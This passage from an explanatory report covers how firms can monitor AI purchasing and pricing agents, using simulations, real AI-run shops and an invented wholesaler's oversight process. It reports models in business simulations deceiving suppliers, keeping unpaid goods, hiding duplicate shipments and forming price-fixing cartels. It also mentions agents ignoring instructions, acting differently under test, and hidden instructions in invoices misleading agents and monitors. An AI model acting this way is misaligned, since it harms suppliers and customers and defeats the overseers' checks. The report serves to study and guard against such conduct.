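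Long and colleagues gave all four roles to language models and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. Several older models did much worse than the students, and two of them broke the ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Newer models did better. With no special setup, total costs were 33% lower than the students' with GPT-5 mini and 77% lower with Qwen-3 4B, a small open model. These averages alone don't justify handing over the ordering, because results varied widely when the researchers ran the same 25-week game 30 times with each model.

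| Model | Average total cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

For GPT-5 mini, the worst run cost more than twice the average, although every run had the same setup and instructions. The researchers also compared Qwen-3 4B's orders for the same week across the 30 runs, with identical customer demand. The retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, but the distributor's and the factory's differed a great deal, and the differences grew over the weeks. The researchers call this the "agent bullwhip". An early difference in one order changes the stock and the backlog, which changes the next order, and so on up the supply chain.

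The variance of an agent's orders can be split into a part caused by changes in demand and a part caused by the agent's own inconsistency. Sharing sales data and smoothing forecasts mainly reduce the first part. A firm has only one order history, so it cannot easily tell from past orders whether a strange one came from demand or from the agent's inconsistency. But it could give the agent the same week's data ten times, without placing any orders, and see how much the answers differ.

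Asking the model repeatedly and taking the most common answer didn't make its orders steadier, even with 100 answers per order. The researchers conclude that the models have no stable stock policy, and that they overreact to backlogs or ignore goods already on the way. Giving each agent a fixed budget worked better, cutting total costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, though by only 3% for Qwen-3 4B. This supports the argument for limits over monitoring, at least for panic buying, but a budget doesn't prevent orders that are too small. Further training on the costs of the whole supply chain gave the largest improvement, but most deployers can't retrain the model or see their suppliers' costs.

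More information sometimes made results worse. Telling every agent the current week's customer demand cut costs for all the models tested. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped an older model further, but the more advanced ones did worse than with the current figure alone.

The beer game is a simple test with one product, and these models are small or no longer new. *AutoVend* (2026) sets a harder problem, in which one agent restocks 20 simulated vending machines in factories, offices and other places from a shared warehouse, and every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five models tested did worse than a rule-based stock-control program. A firm that already orders by formula should therefore keep the formula running beside any new agent, because it costs little and provides a baseline for judging the agent.

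### Real shops with real money

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, tested an AI on the same kind of work in a real shop. A Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, ran a fridge and some baskets of goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and used the messaging service Slack to deal with customers, who were Anthropic staff. Andon Labs staff filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

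The first phase lost money, mostly through ordinary mistakes. Claudius quoted prices for tungsten cubes, which had become popular in the office, without checking what they cost, and it gave discount codes to people who asked. Anthropic reports that Claudius also told customers for a while to pay into an account that didn't exist. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A fixed rule comparing each sale price with the purchase cost would have caught the pricing mistake on the cubes. Someone also needed to check whether Claudius had stopped offering discounts.

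The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius now ran on newer models and had a customer database, stock records that always showed the purchase cost, and a procedure that required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks became rare, and Anthropic counts the procedure among the changes that helped most.

A second AI agent, the shop's "CEO", helped less. Anthropic had installed it partly to stop Claudius giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The CEO approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. If Anthropic had tracked only discounts, the CEO would have looked like a success. The useful figure is the total revenue given up through discounts, free items, refunds and credits. Anthropic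 adds that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, which is a reason to be careful about having one agent approve another's spending.

Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Few compliance teams would think to write a detector for onion futures, but a rule that a person must approve any new type of contract would have covered this one.

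Anthropic's staff enjoyed trying to trick the AI shopkeeper, and so did the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters when they got their own kiosk. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agent at the *Journal*'s kiosk started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. Ordinary customers would probably put an agent under less pressure, although fraudsters have more to gain from tricking it than the staff and reporters did.

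Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that the company had seven AI-run vending machines with more than $14,000 in total sales, and was checking its agents for misconduct such as scamming customers. In 2026 a boutique called Andon Market opened in San Francisco with an agent named Luna in charge of hiring, stock, prices and suppliers. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found human attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves. The title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests that Luna bought too much of at least one product.

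These shops show how an agent handles awkward requests and unfamiliar products, but they are very small, and AI companies helped set them up and watched them closely. Ordering too many candles is a nuisance for one boutique. If a national chain made the same mistake, the candle maker could be left with a warehouse full of stock when the chain skipped its next order.

### How simulated agents treat suppliers, customers and rivals

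Andon Labs also runs a simulated business, Vending-Bench, so no real supplier or customer loses money. In the original, *Vending-Bench* (2025), models could handle each small task but often got worse over long runs, for instance by forgetting orders. In the current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. Some suppliers try to exploit the model, some deliveries come late, and a trusted supplier may go out of business. In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

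The latest results, from 24 September 2026, are in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which covers six solo runs per model, each starting with $500, and four arena games. GPT-6 Sol ended with an average of $14,428, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. None of them colluded on prices, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments and wrote this down as a policy.

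A firm that looked only at its bank balance would see none of this, and might even mistake it for good business. A firm that judged its purchasing agent by the savings it negotiated could make the same mistake, because the agent can save as much money by inventing a rival supplier's quote as by citing a real one.

Conduct also varied between models and did not steadily improve. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and sent rivals to expensive suppliers. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found fewer cartels and no deception of the kind seen in earlier models, but Opus 4.8 earned much less and fell for scam suppliers. A month later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a return to the old tactics. Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a lower quote, planned to make a competitor dependent on it for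 stock, and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

Claude Opus 5 was tested next, in an arena with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could break US competition law, but later moved towards similar deals. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, against two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six arena runs. Customers gain when a price-fixing deal collapses, so the broken truces are hard to judge and the proposal to fix prices is more worrying.

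A new version of a model can earn more money but treat suppliers worse, or the reverse. Deployers should therefore repeat the conduct tests when they upgrade the model behind a purchasing agent, even if the agent's instructions stay the same.

It is less clear how much of the simulated conduct would occur in a real firm. The score counts only money, simulated suppliers can't sue or stop deliveries in anger, and a model may act differently if it detects that it is being tested. There are also few runs of each model, and Andon Labs both designs the test and judges the conduct. Claudius, which dealt with real customers, had the opposite fault and gave too much away, so a monitor should expect errors in both directions. The models, instructions and customers all differed between the two settings, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

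### Prices that rise without an agreement

Pricing agents can push up prices without sending each other messages. Economists had already shown this for Q-learning, an older technique in which a program learns from a long series of trials. Some doubted that firms would use it, because it was slow and costly to train and rivals could exploit it. Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested them in a simulated market with two sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026).

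In each of 300 rounds, both agents set a price, and then each saw both prices, its own sales and its own profit. They couldn't communicate in any other way. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was a computer. In this market, if each unit costs €1 to supply, two competing sellers normally charge about €1.47, and a monopolist who owned both would charge about €1.92 and make roughly 50% more profit.

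The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, using GPT-4. Prices were above the competitive level with both. One set repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profit, and it led to profits close to a monopolist's. The other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and it led to lower prices. A manager could write either sentence without thinking about competition law. The finding held in a repeat with GPT-5.2, and when the two sellers used different pricing algorithms.

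The researchers read the plans the agents wrote for themselves to find out why prices stayed high. Some plans included warnings against starting a price war. When the researchers reran the simulation from an earlier point, with one of these warnings in place of an agent's plan, prices rose, which suggests that the warnings influenced the agents' pricing. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own over several rounds, and to a price rise with rises. Economists know this pattern from human cartels, where the threat of retaliation discourages members from undercutting each other.

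The prices themselves are better evidence than the agents' plans, because searching the plans for suspicious language would have found very little. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans mentioned a price war. The agents wrote about 25,000 plans, so at most about 1% contained the phrase, and a person who read a sample of 50 might well have missed it.

Market division is another pattern to look for, besides matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents competing in a simulation with several products chose how much of each to sell, and they divided the market between them. A detector that compared two firms' prices for the same item could miss this, because each firm would have largely stopped selling what the other sold.

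Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as users of generative AI in pricing. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams and co-authors, which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That study covers AI pricing in general, and its result doesn't prove collusion. Software that better predicts what customers will pay can raise a firm's markup without collusion, and firms that buy such software may differ from the rest in other ways.

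### What a monitor would track

All of the harms above can happen without any single run being unusual, so the most useful measures cover weeks of activity and more than one source of data. The warning signs in the table are illustrations.

| Measure | How to calculate it | A possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Order-variance ratio | Variance of weekly orders divided by variance of weekly sales, for each product | The ratio rises from 2.5 to 6 with no change in lead time |
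| Forecast bias | Average of forecast minus actual sales, as a share of sales | Forecasts are 10% too high for eight weeks |
| Stock-outs | Share of days on which a product is unavailable | A popular product runs out twice as often as last quarter |
| Supplier complaints | Complaints per 100 orders, sorted by cause | Three suppliers dispute agreed terms in one month |
| Price moves that match rivals' | Share of price changes that follow a rival's within a few days, after allowing for shared costs | Both firms' prices rise and stay high while costs are flat |

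The order-variance ratio needs a baseline. A shop with a two-week lead time that forecasts demand from a four-week average should expect a ratio of at least 2.5 from an ordinary formula, so 2.5 is not evidence that the agent is ordering badly. Ordering in batches also raises the ratio, since a firm that buys a lorryload once a month orders nothing in the other weeks. The fairest comparison is with the orders the old formula would have placed given the same data. Staff should calculate the ratio for each product separately, because a surge in one can hide a slump in another in a combined total. A control chart, which marks the range of ordinary variation, can help them decide whether a change is worth investigating.

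Stock-outs can bias an AI agent's forecasts downward, which leads to more stock-outs. If customers want 100 cases and the shop has only 80, it records 80 sales. If the agent then forecasts 80 for the following week and the shop stocks that amount, the shop runs out again, but the forecast looks accurate because it matches recorded sales. When preparing sales data for the forecast, staff can leave out the days when a product was unavailable or estimate what it would have sold.

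Supplier complaints can reveal misconduct that may make the firm's own figures look better, but only if suppliers can reach a person. If every email goes to the agent, it may answer the complaint and close the case itself. Fixed rules can catch some misconduct without a complaint. One rule can match deliveries against payments to catch an agent that keeps goods it hasn't paid for. Another can search outgoing emails for any mention of a competing quote and check that the quote exists in the firm's records.

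Price matching is the hardest measure to interpret. Two petrol stations on the same road may charge the same price because they compete fiercely, and both will raise it when wholesale fuel costs go up. It is more informative if both firms' margins rise and stay high after costs have settled. A firm with many branches could also let people set prices in a few of them and compare margins with the rest. It should store the exact wording of the pricing agent's instructions with each price, so that someone can check whether the wording changed shortly before a jump in margins.

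## How does a monitoring and moderation function work, step by step?

Measures such as order variance and supplier complaints are useful only if someone collects and reads them and has the authority to act on them. An example shows how a fairly small organisation could arrange this.

Pellworth Supplies is an invented wholesaler that sells cleaning products and packaging to hotels and restaurants. Its people, suppliers, figures and mistakes are invented too, but many of its methods come from real companies and published guidance. It has 400 staff and one AI agent, which answers suppliers' emails, matches invoices to orders and deliveries, and places orders. The agent completes 2,000 runs a day: about 900 emails, 800 invoices and 300 orders.

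If a person needed three minutes to read each trace, one day's runs would take 100 hours, which is a day's work for about 13 people. Pellworth can't afford that, so it relies on permissions, automated checks and a few staff who each spend part of the day on the work.

| Job | Who does it at Pellworth |
|---|---|
| Own the agent and answer for what it does | Head of purchasing |
| Keep the register and the conduct policy, and lead incident reviews | Compliance manager |
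| Run the detectors, store the traces and change permissions | IT manager |
| Review flags, and approve large payments and orders | Three accounts clerks and two buyers, in turns |
| Hear appeals | Finance controller, who reviews no flags |
| Suspend the agent | Any reviewer on duty, or the IT manager |
| Restart it after a suspension | Head of purchasing and compliance manager together |
| Withdraw it for good | Managing director |

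One person can stop the agent, but restarting it takes two, because an unnecessary stop loses a few hours' work while a late one could do far more harm. Few social networks would let a moderator on an ordinary shift take the whole service offline, but Pellworth can let one stop the agent because its staff can do the most urgent work by hand for a day.

### Registering the agent and its permissions

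The compliance manager starts by listing every AI system in the firm. Besides the purchasing agent, she finds two that nobody had thought about: a transcription feature in the video-call software and a translation tool that the sales staff use. Each entry gives the system's provider, its model version, one named owner, the records it can open and the actions it can take.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that every agent have its own identity, tied to a person or department, and that one central system issue and track these identities. If an agent uses a clerk's login, nobody can later tell which of the two released a payment. IMDA also advises that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. It acknowledges that current identity software handles some arrangements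 badly, such as an agent that acts for several people with different permissions. Pellworth avoids this problem by giving its agent one fixed set of permissions, whoever sends the request.

AI features inside bought software also need limits. The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, confines such features by default to the product they come in. Pellworth does the same with the transcription feature, which can't open purchasing records.

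A platform's equivalent of the register is its database of user accounts, and the same person is normally behind an account from month to month. But the model behind an agent can change overnight when the provider updates it, even though the login stays the same, so Pellworth records the model version and tests the agent again when the version changes.

### Sorting tasks by what staff can undo

Some of the tasks Pellworth's agent does hardly matter and others could cost a lot of money, so the compliance manager sorts them into tiers instead of rating the agent as a whole. She borrows her method from Dayos, a company that sells AI agents and uses one to handle its own IT requests. IMDA reports that Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

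The agent handles about 60% of Dayos's requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos's account includes no error rates, so it is better evidence of how to sort tasks than of where to set the boundaries between groups.

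| Tier | Tasks at Pellworth | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Tell a supplier a payment date or delivery slot from the records | Act alone; staff read a sample |
| Middle | Release an invoice of up to €2,000 from a known supplier; repeat an order of up to €5,000 | Act alone if the automated checks pass |
| High | Release a larger invoice; place a larger order; buy a product for the first time | Prepare the action and wait at an approval gate |
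| Barred | Change a supplier's bank details; sign a contract; delete records | Nothing, because its login has no access |

The order limit applies to each supplier's total over seven days, so the agent can't avoid it by splitting an order. Orders can also be hard to undo. IMDA points out that an action may be difficult to reverse once it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale.

IMDA gives payments as an example of irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, but it also describes arrangements in which only payments above a set amount need it. If a clerk spent two minutes approving each of Pellworth's 800 daily invoices, the work would take nearly 27 hours a day. Approving only the 100 or so invoices above €2,000 takes a little over three hours, so Pellworth accepts that about 700 payments a day go out without anyone looking at them first.

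Platforms usually rank cases by how severe the harm could be and how many people might see the content. At Pellworth, each payment goes to one supplier, so reach matters less and whether the payment can be reversed matters more.

### Writing the conduct policy

Scale AI, a company that tests AI systems for other firms, begins each project by writing what it calls a "harm taxonomy". According to IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, the document usually has around 15 categories, with examples of safe, bad and borderline output for each. Some cover general dangers such as violence, and others cover the client's business, such as giving bad legal advice. Scale writes for clients whose systems may talk to anyone about anything. Pellworth's agent has three jobs, and eight categories are enough. Four of them look like this:

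| Category | Acceptable | Forbidden | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty with suppliers | Asks for a discount on a large order | Invents a rival's lower quote | Mentions a real quote that expired last month |
| Promises | Gives the due date in the records | Promises payment earlier than the agreed terms | Tells a worried supplier that it will "try" to pay early |
| Outside instructions | Reads an invoice's amount and date | Obeys a line in an invoice that tells it to skip a check | A supplier asks it to send all replies to a new address |
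| Complaints | Passes a complaint to a named buyer | Closes a complaint about its own conduct | A supplier grumbles in an email about something else |

Borderline examples take the longest to write because colleagues who agree on the rule often disagree about these cases. Settling the disagreement in a meeting is easier than settling it during a dispute with a supplier.

The policy's wording also has to work for software. OpenAI has released gpt-oss-safeguard, a language model that classifies text against any written policy an organisation gives it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with ROOST, a non-profit that builds free trust and safety tools, recommends that each policy contain an instruction, definitions, criteria that separate breaches from acceptable cases, and short borderline examples. It also advises avoiding words like "generally", providing a way to refer ambiguous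 cases to a person, and stating which rule takes priority in a conflict. Early tests suggested that the model works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words.

Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, told IT Brew that each rule should also include its reason, because an agent may get round one rule while trying to follow a conflicting one. The first version of Pellworth's rule on duplicate payments follows this advice.

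> **Rule P3: Pay each invoice once**
>
> *Reason:* A supplier may be slow to return a duplicate payment, or may go out of business before returning it.
>
> *Instruction:* Before releasing an invoice, check whether Pellworth has already paid it. If so, do not release it.
>
> *Definition:* "Already paid" means that an earlier payment to the same supplier carries the same invoice number.
>
> *Acceptable:* A supplier sends an invoice with a new number for goods that arrived yesterday. Release it.
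>
> *Forbidden:* A supplier sends a copy of a paid invoice as a reminder. Do not release it.
>
> *Borderline:* An invoice has a new number but the same date and amount as a paid one. Hold it and ask an accounts clerk.
>
> *Priority:* This rule overrides P1, "Pay suppliers by the due date".

The rule goes into the agent's instructions, the reviewers use it to judge flags, and the IT manager turns its definition into an automated check. The check matters most because an agent can ignore an instruction, as the one at PocketOS did.

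Platforms publish their rules so that users can follow them and dispute how they are applied. Pellworth gives suppliers a short summary of its rules but does not disclose the €2,000 limit, since a fraudster who knew it would send invoices for €1,990.

### Deciding what a trace records

Harle Detergents, one of Pellworth's suppliers, bills €1,840 for a delivery, and Pellworth pays. A week later Harle realises that it forgot to charge the deposit on eight pallets, €120 in all, and sends a corrected invoice for €1,960. The agent releases that one too. The trace of the second payment has these fields:

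| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and time | Run 1127, Tuesday, 14:12 |
| Agent | Purchasing agent; instructions version 12; model version of 2 June |
| Acting for | Accounts department |
| Input | Email from Harle, "Corrected invoice attached, replaces 4471"; copy of invoice 4471-B for €1,960 |
| Data read | Delivery note 2093; Harle's standing order for the month |
| Tools called | Payment search for number 4471-B, no results; payment release |
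| Automated checks | Known supplier: pass. Under €2,000: pass. New invoice number: pass |
| Agent's stated reason | "New invoice, goods received, within limit" |
| Change made | €1,960 added to the 17:00 bank transfer |
| Approved by | Nobody; approval not required |

Every check passed, and the only clear sign of trouble was the word "replaces" in Harle's email. The payment would have looked correct in a trace that kept the tool calls but left out the email.

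*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends a similar record of a model's inputs and outputs: the prompts, outside material such as web pages, the reasoning and planned actions, and the final actions. Storing a copy of outside material at the time is important because, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns, manipulated material may exist only briefly, before or during the run. A planted instruction on a supplier's web page could disappear before anyone investigates, leaving a saved link that leads to a harmless page. The agent's stated reason deserves less trust than the rest of the trace, since IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

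Storage isn't much of an obstacle for a firm of this size. Even at a generous one megabyte per trace, 2,000 runs a day add up to about 730 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Full logging would be impractical at the bank Srikumar and Nguyen describe, which has far more activity to record. Privacy is a bigger concern at Pellworth, because the traces contain suppliers' names, phone numbers and bank details, and identify the buyer behind each request.

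The compliance manager therefore decides who may read which traces. Reviewers can open the traces of runs that a detector has flagged or that fall into the random sample. Managers can't search by an employee's name without the compliance manager's written agreement, which makes it harder to use the traces to watch staff. Nobody, including the agent, can edit or delete a trace before its retention period ends. Pellworth keeps traces of ordinary emails for 90 days and those of payments and orders for 18 months. It keeps traces of anything in dispute until the dispute ends, and keeps any trace longer if the law requires it.

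Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format for traces, so that monitoring tools from different companies can read them, with privacy protections designed in from the start. The closest thing to this is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* names the steps of an agent's run, but its status is still "Development", and Greptime (2026), a database company, noted in May that the names could change. An older edition, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, requires tools that capture prompts and answers to let users turn capture off, partly for privacy. Pellworth's IT manager has to check that nobody has turned capture off for payments.

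A reviewer needs to see what the agent read as well as its output. Moderators on a platform can often judge a post by reading it, but someone who reads only the agent's output will miss many of its mistakes, because an email with the wrong delivery date looks just like one with the right date.

### Checking before, during and after an action

Before a payment, Pellworth uses fixed rules to check the supplier, the amount and the invoice number. For orders, a rule compares the quantity with the past year's orders and with the quantity the old stock formula would have given. A language model checks outgoing emails for promises and for claims about rivals' quotes. The fixed rules run first because they cost almost nothing, and the language model is only given emails that mention a price, a date or another company.

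Some firms go further and check actions before they happen. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its payroll. IMDA reports that each month the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists the records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits, and the agent never sees salaries or account numbers.

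Checks during a run detect patterns across steps. In an article promoting its monitoring tools, the software company Red Hat describes a scenario in which an agent's request succeeds but the confirmation arrives too late, so the agent keeps repeating the request and creates 43 duplicate tickets. One retry is normal, but Red Hat suggests an alert should have come after the third. Pellworth's detector stops any run that calls the same tool with the same details three times.

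At 02:00 each night, another set of checks compares the day's results with other records. One adds up all payments for each delivery and flags any delivery for which Pellworth has paid more than the order's total for goods and charges. This check, added only a month ago, catches the second payment to Harle, but nine hours after the money left.

Platforms also scan content before and after it appears, but unlike Pellworth, they can rely on readers to flag problems. Thousands of people may see a bad post and some will report it, whereas an email from the agent usually has one reader, who may not know that it is wrong. Pellworth has more time for checks, though, because a day's delay does no harm to an invoice due in 30 days but may make a comment worthless.

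### Getting flags to the right person in time

The checks flag about 40 runs a day. Each takes six minutes to review, so the clerks and buyers share four hours of work. Clerks review payments and buyers review orders, because only a buyer would know whether 600 boxes of bin liners is a mistake or the start of the hotel season.

Each deadline depends on when a mistake becomes hard to undo. A reviewer must answer a flag on a pending payment before the 17:00 bank transfer, and a flag on an order before the supplier's cut-off for changes. Flags on completed payments must be answered by noon the next day, while those on the tone of an email can wait until Friday. If no reviewer answers in time, the action stays on hold. IMDA recommends the same default when approvers are unreachable. At night, when nobody is on duty, the agent can answer emails and prepare orders but can't release anything.

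A second AI system could prepare the cases. Shen, Raghunandan and colleagues describe an "assistant agent" in *How to Deploy AI Agents for Safety* that summarises the evidence for a reviewer and never takes enforcement action itself. They report that at the software company Notion, agents that investigate alerts do in a few minutes what used to take a person an hour. An assistant might save Pellworth an hour or two a day, but it would also be open to attack. Connor Tabarrok, of the evaluation company Equistamp, told IT Brew that monitoring systems can become targets through the logs they read. A hidden instruction in an invoice could mislead the assistant just as it misled the agent. Pellworth decides to have its reviewers read the original invoice and email.

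Reviewers may also benefit from the behaviour they review, unlike platform moderators, who seldom gain anything when a user's post stays up. A buyer at Pellworth, for example, may have savings targets that the agent helps to meet, so Pellworth sends any flag about honesty with suppliers to a clerk in accounts.

### From a hold to a withdrawal

Reviewers can choose among six responses, from the mildest to the most severe:

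1. Hold: the clerk keeps an invoice back until the supplier has answered a question.
2. Correct: the buyer writes to a supplier to whom the agent gave a wrong delivery date.
3. Reverse: the buyer cancels an order, or the clerk recovers a payment.
4. Narrow permissions: the IT manager lowers the payment limit from €2,000 to €500, or removes one task.
5. Suspend: the reviewer disables the agent's login, and the work in its queue goes to staff.
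6. Withdraw: the managing director ends its use.

The first three deal with a single result and the others with the agent itself. A reviewer often needs one of each, because recovering a bad payment, for example, doesn't stop the agent from making another.

Suspending the agent creates a lot of work for staff. If each of its tasks took them four minutes, covering for it for a day would take 133 hours, or about 18 people. They could handle the urgent orders and leave most of the rest, but not for long. Narrowing the agent's permissions is often better because it can continue with what it does well. Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells software for isolating single agents, compares a total shutdown to closing an assembly plant because one machine has a fault. He also told IT Brew that a rogue agent is usually stuck in a loop and wasting money rather than attacking anyone.

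Staff can take over from an agent only if they still know how to do the work. IMDA warns that people may lose basic skills as agents take on their tasks, and then be unable to step in when an agent fails. To stay in practice, Pellworth's clerks match invoices by hand for one morning a month, which also shows whether they and the agent reach the same answers.

Many platforms count strikes against an account and let old ones expire, since people can learn from a warning. Expiry makes little sense for Pellworth's agent, because a fault in its instructions or checks will still be there in six months if nobody has changed them, however few breaches the detectors have caught since.

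### Pellworth pays twice for one delivery

On Wednesday at 08:30 a clerk opens the flag on Harle's delivery. The case shows two payments, €1,840 and €1,960, against one delivery note. She reads the trace, finds "replaces 4471" in Harle's email and confirms that Pellworth has paid twice.

First, she stops the error from spreading. Other suppliers may have sent corrected invoices that morning, so she asks the IT manager to narrow the agent's permissions. Until further notice, any invoice for a delivery Pellworth has already paid for goes to a clerk. The change takes ten minutes, and the agent keeps handling everything else.

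She then writes to Harle, explains the mistake and asks for €1,960 back. Her message includes the finance controller's name and phone number in case Harle disagrees. Harle does disagree, because if it returned the whole second payment, it would never receive the pallet deposit.

The finance controller, who hasn't worked on the case, checks the delivery note and finds that the warehouse signed for eight pallets at €15 each, so Harle is right. Pellworth paid €3,800 but owed €1,960, so it overpaid by €1,840. She corrects the claim the same day and apologises, and Harle deducts the overpayment from its next invoice.

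The clerk had assumed that the second invoice was the wrong one, as it would be with an ordinary duplicate, but the first was incomplete. Without the appeal, Pellworth would have replaced its agent's mistake with the clerk's smaller one, and Harle would have lost €120.

### Who can contest a result

IMDA recommends giving people who deal with an agent a human to contact if it malfunctions or they are unhappy with a decision. Every email from Pellworth's agent carries a notice that an AI system wrote it and an address that only people read. Suppliers can contest a late payment or a rejected invoice, customers a cancelled delivery, and employees a refused purchase request. The finance controller answers within five working days and gives a reason. Pellworth doesn't deduct disputed money while she decides.

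These rights resemble a user's right to appeal when a platform removes a post. But a user normally notices that the post has gone, while someone affected by a purchasing agent may not know there was anything to contest. If the agent stops asking a small supplier for quotes, the supplier hears nothing. So each quarter the head of purchasing lists the suppliers whose orders have dropped by more than half, and a buyer phones them.

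Appeals also give a biased sample of mistakes, because people contest the ones that hurt them. Harle objected to losing €120 but hadn't mentioned the extra €1,840 in its account. Pellworth can't count on suppliers to report overpayments, so it has to find them itself.

### Reviewing the incident and changing the rule

The following week the compliance manager meets with the clerk, the IT manager and the head of purchasing. They start by acknowledging that the agent didn't break the wording of rule P3. The corrected invoice had a new number, so under the rule's definition Pellworth hadn't "already paid" it. The invoice also didn't match the borderline example, because the date and amount were different.

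Trust and safety teams on platforms often meet cases that their rules don't cover. Shen and colleagues propose putting these cases in a separate "needs classification" queue, so that staff can study a new pattern and perhaps add it to the rules. Without such a queue, a reviewer might close the case as "no breach" and the rules would still not cover the pattern.

The IT manager runs the nightly check, now a month old, on all payments made since Pellworth introduced the agent, and finds six more double payments, worth €7,300 in total. None of the suppliers had reported them.

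The compliance manager then drafts a new definition, under which "already paid" means that Pellworth has paid any invoice for the same delivery. Before adopting it, she tests it on the previous month's invoices, as OpenAI's guide suggests for new policies. The draft would have held 55 invoices, 54 of them legitimate, because some suppliers bill one delivery in two parts. Her second draft compares the total billed for a delivery with the goods and charges Pellworth received. It would have held only four invoices, including Harle's. This draft becomes version 2 of the rule, with the corrected invoice as its new borderline example.

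The most useful change is to the payment schedule rather than the AI system. Payments the agent releases now wait for the next day's bank transfer, so the nightly check runs before the money leaves. Suppliers still receive their money within the agreed 30 days.

Harle's case becomes a permanent test that the agent must pass whenever something important changes. IMDA suggests deciding in advance which changes require a review, such as a model update, a new tool, a change in the business or a drop in performance. It also suggests reviewing small prompt changes more lightly than a new model. Finally, the compliance manager writes a one-page account for staff, without Harle's name or bank details. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends redacting sensitive information when organisations share incident reports.

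When a platform changes a rule, it has to tell its users and give them time to adapt, but Pellworth can change its agent's instructions in a minute. This makes careless changes easy. An extra sentence about duplicate invoices could make the agent hold too many legitimate invoices, so Pellworth runs even small corrections through the stored tests first.

### Free tools from platform work

Several trust and safety tools are free to use and adapt. ROOST divides the work on platforms into four parts, and offers one tool for detection and investigation and another for review and enforcement.

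Osprey handles detection and investigation. Staff write rules that run on events as they happen, and they also search past events for patterns. Discord, the chat service, built the original. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* reports that Osprey processes more than 50 million events a day in production at services such as the social network Bluesky, about 25,000 times the number of Pellworth's daily runs. For a wholesaler, a few scheduled database queries would do the same job and need less maintenance.

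Coop, which handles review and enforcement, is a closer fit. It sends flagged items to queues, shows reviewers the context and records their decisions. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* describes three features that Pellworth needs: administrators can turn on appeals, give each role its own permissions, and require reviewers to choose a policy reason before they act. Organisations can run Coop on their own computers, and ROOST lists one company, Musubi, that offers a hosted version. However, ROOST designed Coop for user content and put child safety first, so Pellworth's IT manager would have to connect it to the accounting software and define actions such as "hold invoice". Coop also doesn't work with Osprey yet. The ticket system that Pellworth's IT helpdesk already uses could route flags and record decisions with less effort, provided the IT manager adds a required field for the rule and a separate queue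 for appeals.

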